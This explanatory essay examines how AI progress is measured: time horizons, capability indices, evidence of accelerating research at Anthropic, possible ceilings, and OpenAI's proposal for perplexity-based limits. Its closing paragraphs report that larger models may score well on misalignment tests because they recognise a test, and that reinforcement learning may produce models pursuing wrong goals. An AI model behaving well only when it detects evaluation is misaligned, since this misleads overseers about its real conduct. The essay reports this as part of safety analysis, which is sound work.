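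METR instead measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes human experts. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer, METR's Joel Becker explained that a model that matches experts on a benchmark may not match them in the setting a user cares about. METR times experts on tasks of very different lengths, has the model try the same tasks, and fits an S-shaped curve relating the model's success rate to the logarithm of the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%.

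Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. If success rates follow an S-shaped curve, each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third. The model would therefore succeed at 40% of tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon, and at 31% of tasks four times as long.

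Because the curve is so flat, small differences in success rate produce large differences in the horizon. If Opus 4.5 had succeeded at 60% of the tasks lasting 4 hours and 49 minutes, and done correspondingly better at other lengths, its 50% horizon would have been about twice as long. METR thought the upper end of the model's range, over 20 hours, was probably noise from too little test data.

### A one-off rise or a steeper slope

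Suppose a developer's scores have been rising by 12 points a year, and then it releases a model six points above the trend. What this means for later models depends on the cause:

| What happened | Lead over the old trend at release | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer brought forward an improvement it would have made anyway | 6 months | none | none |
| The developer made a lasting one-off gain | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
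| The developer made a one-off gain and also doubled its rate of progress | 6 months | 18 months | 30 months |

On the day of the release, nobody can use the score alone to tell these cases apart. Results from later models are needed, and by then the forecasts that depended on the answer may be out of date.

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested for both kinds of change on four measures: its Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon, the mathematics index, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks. For each measure, it compared eight curves, ranging from a straight line, the slowest, to a hyperbola, the fastest, which reaches infinity on a definite date. The others included a line with one bend, separate lines for reasoning models and other models, and an exponential.

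The researchers judged each curve by how well it predicted later models rather than by how well it fit past data. They fitted it to the early models, measured how far it missed the later ones, then added one more model to the early group and repeated the test. They judged the curves mainly by the size of their errors over the following six months.

Progress had accelerated on three of the four measures. Across these three, the pair of separate lines did best. Reasoning models started above the older trend and then improved about two to three times as fast. This conclusion held across four ways of preparing the data, including one meant to stop frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

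A single straight line fit the WeirdML V2 scores best. Epoch AI suggests that this is because models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and developers haven't been training them for those conditions. The researchers also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so they could easily have missed a change in the trend.

The evidence for some acceleration is strong, but the evidence for its exact form is much weaker. Several other accelerating curves fit individual measures almost as well as the two lines did, and they would give very different forecasts for 2028. The term "reasoning models" also covers several changes that developers made within the same few months: they used more reinforcement learning, let models compute for longer while answering, and trained them to write out their reasoning.

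The two-line curve also relies on hindsight. In 2026 the researchers knew that reasoning models mattered enough to have their own line, but a forecaster in mid-2024 would have had only one line to extend.

#### How large was the rise?

Among Epoch AI's published scores, the best rose from 118.6 for GPT-3.5 in March 2022 to 132.3 for Gemini 1.5 Pro in May 2024, or just over six points a year. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 then scored 142.3 in December 2024. At the earlier rate, the ten-point gain would have taken about 19 months, but it took seven, which put o1 roughly a year ahead of the trend. The older scores have wide ranges, so the true lead could have been considerably shorter or longer. Even so, this is probably the clearest jump in the public record.

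Epoch AI also estimates that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as it had over the two years before, and that METR's horizon began to grow 40% faster in October 2024. The April date is puzzling because OpenAI did not release its first reasoning model, o1-preview, until September.

The fitting method may explain the early date. If researchers fit two lines that have to meet, a sudden rise in scores makes them meet earlier. For example, suppose that in September progress speeds up from 8 to 16 points a year and scores also jump by three points. The steeper line, extended backwards, crosses the old one four and a half months earlier, in late April or early May.

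METR has since revised its time horizons upwards. According to *METR Time Horizons*, it added longer tasks, removed flawed ones, and found that horizons were doubling every three to four months rather than every seven. At the faster rate, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year instead of 3.3-fold.

The essay predicts that this growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of training compute. A developer that uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold by adding only 9% to the total, but a developer that already uses half would need 5.5 times as much compute in total. So a steeper slope can also be temporary, although it may last for years.

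Anthropic's models, like OpenAI's, scored higher in this period without better pretraining. According to Kaplan's figures, reported by IT之家, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on AECI, Anthropic's version of the index.

### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview looked like another discontinuity when Anthropic announced it on April 7, 2026. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, a model announced nine days later, the company fitted a straight line to the AECI scores of eight of its leading models up to Claude Opus 4.6. The line rose by 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead of the trend (5.8 / 13.6 = 0.43 years).

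Another estimate, found by multiplying the rate of progress by the time elapsed, is that the jump equaled 8.6 months of progress at the earlier rate. Anthropic calculated that progress after Opus 4.6 was 4.28 times as fast as before, and Opus 4.6 came out in early February, two months before the Mythos announcement.

The estimates differ for two reasons. The 8.6 months include the two months that passed anyway, so the lead over the trend is only 6.6 months. The rest of the gap comes from the rate. Anthropic's fit gives 67.4 points a year, or about 11 points in two months, but the scores on its graph rose by only about eight points, from roughly 153 to 161. At 13.6 points a year, eight points is seven months of progress, and subtracting the two months that passed gives five months again. Five months is therefore the better estimate of how far ahead of the trend Mythos was.

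The 4.28 figure also depends heavily on where the faster period begins. When Anthropic started that period at Opus 4.5, which came out about ten weeks before Opus 4.6, the speedup was only a factor of 1.86. The faster period includes so few models that one high score can change its slope a lot.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd lists four possible explanations for the jump. It could have been a fluke, or Anthropic catching up after lagging behind other companies on the index. Anthropic could have used an unusually large amount of training compute, which it could not keep increasing at that rate. Models could have begun to learn general skills for working as agents, in which case progress on agentic tasks should keep accelerating. Finally, AI could already have been speeding up Anthropic's research.

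Todd notes that Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests it was about five times larger. Opus 4.7's result fits the explanation that Mythos improved because of its size. Opus 4.7 was only one point above the old trend, which is a lead of less than a month and well within the margin of error. If Anthropic had found a faster way to improve its models in general, one might expect Opus 4.7 to have benefited too. But this is only weak evidence against a faster trend, because Anthropic had little time to use Mythos in developing Opus 4.7. In April 2026, the most reasonable interpretation was a one-off rise from a larger model, but nobody could rule out the start of a faster trend.

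METR's test could not show whether Mythos Preview was a jump ahead of the trend. It put the model's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, with a very wide uncertainty range, because it had too few tasks long enough to test the model well. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. If horizons double every four months, a model released two months after Opus 4.6 should reach about 17 hours on the old trend, or about 40 if it is five months ahead of the trend. A result of "at least 16 hours" fits both, so a test that is too easy can hide a jump, as a broad average can.

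### Scales without a natural unit

Gary Marcus objects to time horizons altogether. He thinks a 50% success rate is too low a bar, and that the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to how difficult it is for a machine. METR partly addresses the first objection, which is about usefulness, by also publishing 80% horizons. The second is more damaging because it implies that the scale may not measure any single thing.

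*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, tentatively puts the 50% horizon of public models in March 2026 at between a month and several years of human work, for software tasks whose results are easy to check. A working month is around 160 hours, at least 13 times METR's estimate for Opus 4.6. Both estimates could be right, because they cover different tasks. If they are, a model's horizon depends heavily on which tasks a tester includes, and METR could change its estimate a great deal by replacing half of its tasks.

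Capability scores have no natural unit either. Nobody has shown that the step from 130 to 140 on Epoch AI's index is as large as the step from 150 to 160. The S-shaped formula treats the steps as equal by assuming that each additional point multiplies the odds of success on a given question by the same factor. A different assumption about the spread of difficulties could stretch or compress the top of the scale, which would change how fast recent progress appears to be.

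Whether progress is accelerating can depend on the scale used to measure it. Suppose a time horizon goes from 1 hour to 2, 4 and 8 hours in successive years. Progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, because the horizon doubles every year, but it is accelerating when measured in hours, because the yearly gains are 1, 2 and 4. Both descriptions are correct, and the data can't determine which scale is right.

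Training loss has the same weakness. OpenAI expects its loss curve to flatten as it approaches the unknown limit on how well text can be predicted, but expects each further small improvement in loss to bring a larger gain in ability. Progress could therefore accelerate even as the loss curve flattens.

Some comparisons don't depend on the choice of scale. If other companies match a model's score five months after its release, that model was five months ahead of them, whether the scale is in points, hours or anything else that ranks models in the same order. A smooth change of scale can turn a straight line into a curve, but it can't produce a sudden break. Epoch AI found a break at roughly the same time on three measures with different tasks, so the break that came with reasoning models is unlikely to be an artifact of the units. Small changes in slope on a single index deserve much less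 confidence.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

Between August 12 and October 29, 2026, METR had access to Anthropic's internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. It also interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The finding surprised many forecasters, including METR's own team.

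The main public evidence is AECI. Anthropic's scores grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgment is less certain, and it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

The unreleased models were especially important here. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, according to The Indian Express. The company's earlier system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an acceleration of 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher because it includes these newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

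They also help to settle whether Mythos was a one-time jump or part of a lasting change. Mowshowitz writes that someone who looked only at the public models could argue for a single step at Mythos followed by progress at the old rate. The internal models make that argument very hard to defend. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, likewise reports that METR considered a lasting change more plausible than a one-time jump because of the newer models. Outsiders learned this only in November, although Anthropic had the first of the three models in July.

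#### How firm is the figure of 1.9?

The confidence interval makes the result look more certain than it is. Brinsa points out that it reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. It also depends on a single assumption about how difficult the tasks are. The problem of units has practical consequences here, because other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. METR thought most of these analyses fitted the data about equally well.

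*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

Anthropic's earlier progress may also have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later increase. Epoch AI's public scores offer some support for this. Claude 3 Opus had the highest score on the list in February 2024, at 126.6. By November 2025, Anthropic's best model scored 149.9, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0. Over that period, Anthropic's best score rose by about 13.5 points a year, while the best score in the field rose by about 16. Part of Anthropic's later acceleration could therefore be catching up, as Todd suggested for Mythos.

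The figure could also be too low. METR mentions signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and evidence that AECI has sometimes understated gains in what models can do in the real world. But AECI concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check. OpenAI's records of its own agents show that models can do much worse on ordinary research tasks, so progress could double on AECI without doubling on those tasks.

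#### What Anthropic removed

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it cut most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says that much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. That is a reasonable concern if one believes the acceleration is dangerous. But with the cuts, outsiders can examine only the AECI analysis, the weaker part of the case, and have to trust METR about the rest.

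There is some reason to trust METR. KSL reports that it accepts no payment from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models. It also criticised Anthropic, finding that the company's public risk report from August understated the acceleration under way at the time. In that report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, according to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

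The difference between "not yet two" and "about two" matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling as a "dramatic acceleration". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

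METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, not 80% of the research. If Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase. Without AI's contribution, they would still be improving about 1.2 times as fast as before.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration that began in late 2025. It is much less sure how much AI contributed, and thinks other factors probably played a large role at the start. Kaplan's disclosures fit the conclusion about compute. IT之家 reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 calculations, and many with far fewer, while Bengio and colleagues had put the industry's largest runs above that level.

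AI's contribution has been hard to measure directly. In an early 2025 experiment, METR found that software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). METR (2026) later judged that developers were probably getting more benefit from AI by early 2026, but its new data were very weak evidence of how much more. It had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who took part, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several agents at once.

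The amount of code a company produces is easier to measure. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, put this figure into several standard economic models, and all of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output. He had to assume that the new code was as good and as concise as the old code, which is a significant assumption when AI writes most of the new code. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

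Anthropic's employees gave a far higher figure in informal polls in October, when they estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. The employees answered quickly, and someone who can set up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for the result.

Nobody knows how much gains in individual productivity speed up overall progress. Earlier in 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated that making staff four times as productive would speed up progress by about 1.75 times. Anthropic estimated that staff would have to be about 40 times as productive to double the pace of progress. If progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, a twelvefold gain speeds it up by 2.7 times on Greenblatt's estimate and by 1.6 times on Anthropic's. METR's figure of 1.9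 lies between the two, so it is consistent with the polls, but a considerably higher or lower figure would have been equally consistent with them.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Staff supervised this work, and Anthropic's own models produced the ratings, which makes them hard for anyone else to check. According to METR, AI was still speeding up research mainly as an assistant, but there were signs that it would soon contribute more on its own.

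OpenAI gives AI less credit for its own recent progress. Its pretraining loss began to fall much faster in 2026, which it attributes mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation. This doesn't contradict METR, because the companies and measures differ. OpenAI's loss curve may also exaggerate the change. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is a measurement artifact, though Mowshowitz doubts this. Mowshowitz also reports that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into tokens.

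Pachocki expects the role of AI to grow, possibly in another jump. He points to the sudden run of mathematical results from OpenAI's models, and thinks the same could happen in pretraining research as soon as 2027. However, mathematicians can check a proof without a large experiment, whereas researchers have to train models to test a new pretraining idea.

Whether the acceleration continues depends largely on such constraints. If better models speed up research, and faster research produces better models sooner, progress could keep accelerating. But if each improvement is harder to find than the last, the extra research effort might only keep progress at its current rate. METR saw no sign that limits on algorithms, data, or the compute for training and experiments would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident in this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks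 changed several times as it got more detailed information. Anthropic removed METR's analysis of the bottlenecks from the public version.

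## Whether any ceiling is in sight

METR found nothing likely to stop Anthropic's progress, but it looked only 12 months ahead. Over a longer period, whether a ceiling is in sight depends on the kind of ceiling: the top score on a test, the ability of the best human experts, the supply of chips, power, data and money, or a theoretical limit. Models already score near the maximum on many tests, and in mathematics they have gone beyond what people had achieved.

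### The top of a test

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many disciplines, because few existing tests were still hard for models. When Phan and colleagues published it in January 2025, the best model scored 8% on the full set. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2%. Fable could use tools, which may account for some of the gain.

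A graph of these scores must soon flatten, even if models keep improving, because little room is left above them. Under Epoch AI's S-shaped formula, if the exam behaves like a single question with a = 1, going from 8% to 74.2% takes a rise in ability of 3.5 units, and going from 74.2% to 99% takes another 3.5. Models could therefore improve as much again as they did in those 22 months while the score rose by only 25 points. Above 99%, the exam hardly measures differences in ability, because a model 10 units above the exam's difficulty and one 20 units above it would both get practically every question right.

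The real maximum may also be lower than 100%. If the answer key were wrong on 5% of the questions, a model that was always right would score 95%. The exam's makers have since released a refined version with 1,000 questions, on which Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% in October.

A very high score doesn't show that a model has mastered a subject, either. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, language models were beating people on a reading comprehension test by 2018 but were still useless for most tasks.

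Saturation is a practical problem for safety because companies use tests to show what a model cannot do. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI justify releasing a model partly by pointing to an upper bound on its risks. If a model fails a test of a dangerous skill, the company has evidence for such a bound. Once the model passes, the company needs a harder test, which may not exist for some skills. The article suggests measuring models on problems that nobody has solved, such as the open problems in the FrontierMath collection, which can also show whether a model has gone beyond what people have achieved.

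### The level of the best people

One simple reason to expect models to stop at about human level is that they learn in pretraining to predict text that people wrote. A perfect imitator would apparently write only as well as its sources.

Learning from human text does not necessarily stop at human level, because predicting a text can be harder than writing it. For example, someone can multiply two large prime numbers and write down the product followed by the primes. To predict the primes from the product, a model has to factor it, which is far harder than multiplying. Pretraining therefore rewards some abilities that the writers did not have. But such passages are rare, and a model may never learn the skills they require, so learning from text could still become slow at human level.

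Reinforcement learning on checkable answers gets past human level more directly. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program marks each one, and training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. No person has to know the solution, as long as the program can check it. AlphaZero became stronger than any human chess player in a similar way, with the rules of chess determining who won each game.

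The model has to succeed occasionally to learn, and human text gives it a starting point. With a 1% chance of solving a problem, it has a 92% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts. With a one-in-a-million chance, it would almost certainly fail all 256 times and have nothing to learn from. Developers therefore need problems at the edge of what the model can do, and learning to solve those can bring harder ones within reach.

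#### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics suits this method especially well because a computer can check a whole proof. Mathematicians write the proof in a programming language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel verifies every step. The kernel can check proofs that are far too long for anyone to read.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of the prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines long. As the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains, a valid proof can still prove the wrong statement, so volunteers also compared Alpöge's theorem with a version that experts had already vetted. Two independent tools confirmed that they matched, and several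 proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors.

The argument was checked faster than it was understood. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge said he was presenting it "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". He also wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The result is therefore joint work by a mathematician and a model, although the model seems to have done most of the last part.

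OpenAI's results from October are better evidence of what a model can do by itself. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents attempted about 4,000 open problems and solved 372. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* adds that they mostly worked from a single prompt and averaged about three hours of computing per solution. Ninety of the solved problems were on a list of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics.

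#### How broad the results are

A count of resolved problems is more informative than a few famous proofs, which could be luck. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months before December 2026, during the wave of AI results. Mathematicians resolved fewer than 32 from 1992 to 2025, and never more than four in a year.

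djbinder found no support for the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which can require more searching than insight. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results from the past decade.

Human achievement is clearly not a ceiling for AI in mathematics. It is harder to establish whether these results were beyond human *ability*, because people might have reached some of them eventually. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* mentions a mathematician working alone who had come close to a similar result on the Riemann hypothesis, though his proof had substantial gaps. AI can also attempt thousands of problems at once, including many that few people had time for. This explains its success on a long list of neglected problems much better than its success on the Riemann hypothesis,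 which generations of mathematicians had tried to prove.

The failures are the most likely source of information about a possible limit. OpenAI's agents failed on about nine problems in ten, and the company has not disclosed which ones. Outsiders would have to interpret even a list of them carefully, because one model may solve in November a problem that another failed to solve in October. The Riemann hypothesis, which states that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line, is an example. In October, OpenAI's agents proved that a strip of fixed width contains none of these zeros, which was far more than anyone had proved before. The full proof came 45 days later.

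Open problems will not last indefinitely as a measure of ability. Tao (2026), a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, compares good problems to drinking water, which can run short even in a country surrounded by ocean. Anyone can invent a new problem, such as finding a very distant digit of pi, but most invented problems are too easy, too hard or lead nowhere. If models solve the good ones faster than mathematicians find more, they will saturate this test too.

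#### Where nobody can check the answer

A physical theory can be consistent and still be wrong about the world, so physicists have to test it by experiment. Defector reports that an OpenAI researcher spent 400 million tokens on a quantum theory of gravity without getting a realistic one. This failure shows that a great deal of reasoning can leave a question open when there is no quick way to test the answer. It is not evidence that AI stops at human level, because no physicist has found a realistic theory either.

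In law, philosophy or management, people usually judge whether an answer is good. They can often recognise better work than they can produce, so training on their judgments could take a model somewhat above their own level. But if two answers are both too good for anyone to assess properly, the reward no longer depends on which is better. A ceiling set by human ability is therefore most plausible in these fields. METR's finding that models designed no useful tests for AI systems is consistent with such a ceiling, but the models may not have reached it yet.

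### Chips, power, data and money

A shortage of inputs could slow progress even if models have no limit of their own. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 calculations would probably be feasible by 2030, with electricity as the tightest constraint and the supply of chips next. The largest runs had probably passed 10^26 by the start of 2026. If training compute keeps growing at its recent rate of fivefold a year, it will take about 4.7 years to rise from 10^26 to Epoch AI's figure, so that rate could just about last until 2030.

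More recent chip figures suggest this will be difficult. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If the largest training run grows fivefold a year while the supply of new chips grows only 2.5-fold, the run's share of that supply doubles every year. A share of 3% would grow to nearly all the new chips in five years, leaving almost none for customers. Developers can delay this by training for longer or also using older chips, but training runs cannot grow faster than the chip supply indefinitely.

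Power supply is a constraint at individual sites as well as nationally. The largest AI data center operating in September 2026, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, had an estimated 946 megawatts of power for its computers. Epoch AI's 2024 study projected that single sites could reach 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, which leaves room for about fivefold growth at most. To use more power than that, developers would have to spread a training run over several sites, which requires very fast connections between them.

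Epoch AI has also estimated that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, and that developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. That is roughly enough to train a model with 15 trillion parameters at Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. Training it would take about 2.7 × 10^28 calculations, at six per parameter per token. That is 270 times as many as a 10^26 run, or about three and a half years of growth at fivefold a year. Developers can go further by repeating text, adding images and video, or having models generate new data. Reinforcement learning also creates its own data, since each marked attempt is a new example, but only for tasks that someone can mark.

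#### The money

Growth in spending looks the hardest to sustain. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to about $740 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Fortune, compared with about $410 billion in 2025. If their spending kept growing at that rate, it would reach nearly $8 trillion in 2030, or about a quarter of the current annual output of the United States. Spending growth will almost certainly slow well before then. Compute can still grow after that because newer chips do more work per dollar, but more slowly.

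Investors also want to see revenue. Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, almost unchanged from two months earlier and nearly 20% below its target. Four of its computing contracts total about $710 billion over several years, or 14 times that annual revenue. OpenAI did not confirm the revenue figure but said its billing to businesses had doubled in the third quarter. Shares in two of its suppliers, Oracle and CoreWeave, fell 9.4% and 12% the next day.

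Any limit that funding places on AI progress would depend partly on what investors believe. They pay for data centers because they expect better models to earn much more. If they came to think AI was near a ceiling, they would spend less and progress would slow, whether or not they were right.

#### Getting more from the same inputs

All these estimates assume that better models need more compute. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disputes this, pointing to the modest compute used to train most of the company's 2026 models. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* reports his view that many recent gains came from better algorithms, and that progress could speed up without much larger training runs as AI takes over more of the research. Since June, Anthropic has also recommended that rules for large developers start at 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the threshold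 it previously supported, because the higher one would miss some powerful models.

Better algorithms would considerably reduce the effect of a limit on compute. Suppose that each year training compute grows fivefold and better methods make each calculation three times as productive. The combined gain is fifteenfold a year. If compute stopped growing, the gain would still be threefold a year, so developers would need about two and a half years to make the progress they previously made in one. However, researchers need compute to test new methods, so a shortage of chips would probably slow improvements in algorithms too.

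#### Four scenarios to 2030

The OECD has described four scenarios for AI up to 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues at its recent pace or accelerates. Bengio and colleagues, who drew on this work, suggest that bottlenecks in data or energy could lead to a slowdown or plateau, while AI that speeds up AI research could lead to a dramatic acceleration.

The results of 2026 are more recent than this work, and they rule out a stall that began at the end of 2025, but not one that begins in 2027 or 2028, when shortages of chips, power and money may be more severe. The evidence from inside Anthropic favours acceleration in the short term, but progress could still slow later, especially if AI companies are using up their spare capacity.

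### The floor under the loss

The scaling formula contains the only precise limit in this discussion: E, the loss that even a perfect predictor would have.

Researchers don't know where this floor is. Chinchilla's loss is about 0.25 above it with Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, but only about 0.16 above it with Besiroglu and colleagues' refit, even though both estimates come largely from the same training runs. The floor also depends on the type of text, since code is more predictable than conversation, and on how much of the earlier text the model can use. In OpenAI's article on perplexity, Pachocki lists the unknown floor among the measure's weaknesses.

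Even an exact value for E would not show how useful a model could become. Loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens require little thought. If one token in a thousand is a step that requires insight, and a model's probability for the right token at these steps rises from 1% to 90%, its loss there falls by 4.5, but its average loss falls by only 0.0045. That is less than 2% of the gap between Chinchilla's loss and the published floor. Yet for a proof with ten such steps, the chance of getting all of them right rises from 1 in 10^20 to 35%.

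Alternatively, much of the remaining loss may come from details that hardly matter, such as whether a writer chose "big" or "large". A developer could then spend a fortune getting closer to the floor without making the model noticeably more useful.

The floor, E, applies only to prediction. A model trained by reinforcement learning to prove theorems does not have to predict what a mathematician would have written, so E does not limit how well it can do.

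Theory sets limits on particular tasks. No program can determine, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop. A perfect player of noughts and crosses cannot beat another perfect player. Narayanan and Kapoor think chance sets a similar limit on forecasting elections. These limits are specific to each task, and many of them apply to people as well as machines.

### OpenAI's proposal for an agreed limit

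In November 2026, OpenAI proposed that AI companies set a ceiling themselves. Pachocki suggested common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would commit not to exceed until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. His example of a milestone was a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, supported the idea eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and argued that something vastly beyond human understanding might be uncontrollable even if it were perfectly aligned.

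Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. It can be read as the number of equally likely tokens among which the model is, in effect, choosing. OpenAI's figures for its own code translate as follows:

| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What OpenAI associates with this level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
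| Later model | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% | Solutions to open problems in mathematics |
| Not yet announced | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50% | Further transformative abilities, not yet known |

The steps are small, and no one can tell from the numbers which ability will come next. Mowshowitz is not convinced that the lower loss caused the jump in mathematics, because nearly everything about the models was improving over the same period.

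Perplexity is appealing because it doesn't saturate the way an exam does. OpenAI has used it since before GPT-3, while most benchmarks from that time are now useless. A limit based on perplexity would also apply to abilities that have no test, which is a considerable advantage if nobody can foresee them.

#### Comparing companies

A common limit only works if companies' scores are comparable, but companies train on different data, test on different text and split text into tokens differently. Suppose one company's model divides a 100-byte passage into 25 tokens with a loss of 0.8 each, and another's divides it into 20 tokens with a loss of 1.0 each. Both have a total loss of 20, so they predict the passage equally well, even though the second has a higher loss per token. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes gives both models the same score, and Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief,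 has suggested reporting scores this way.

Microsoft has shown that a direct comparison is possible. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's text and got a loss of 0.819, close to that of the base model for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Microsoft already used the same tokens as OpenAI and had access to the private test text. If OpenAI gave that text to every developer, some might train on it, deliberately or not, which would make the scores meaningless.

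The proposal is also unfinished. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date, and that researchers at Google DeepMind object that a low score does not prove a model is accurate. Infobae adds that OpenAI named no one to enforce the limits and gave governments no role.

#### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as a basis for a limit. The most important is that it does not account for reinforcement learning, so a cap on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes his conclusion that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

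Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily cheat. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), he thinks a developer could, at almost no cost, change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable.

The third is that a cap could make AI more dangerous. A company that could not improve its pretraining would do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that pursue the wrong goals. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. IT之家 reports that the company's automated measure of misaligned behaviour also falls as its pretrained models get larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan acknowledges that this is weak evidence, because the larger models are better at recognising a test and may behave well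 for that reason.

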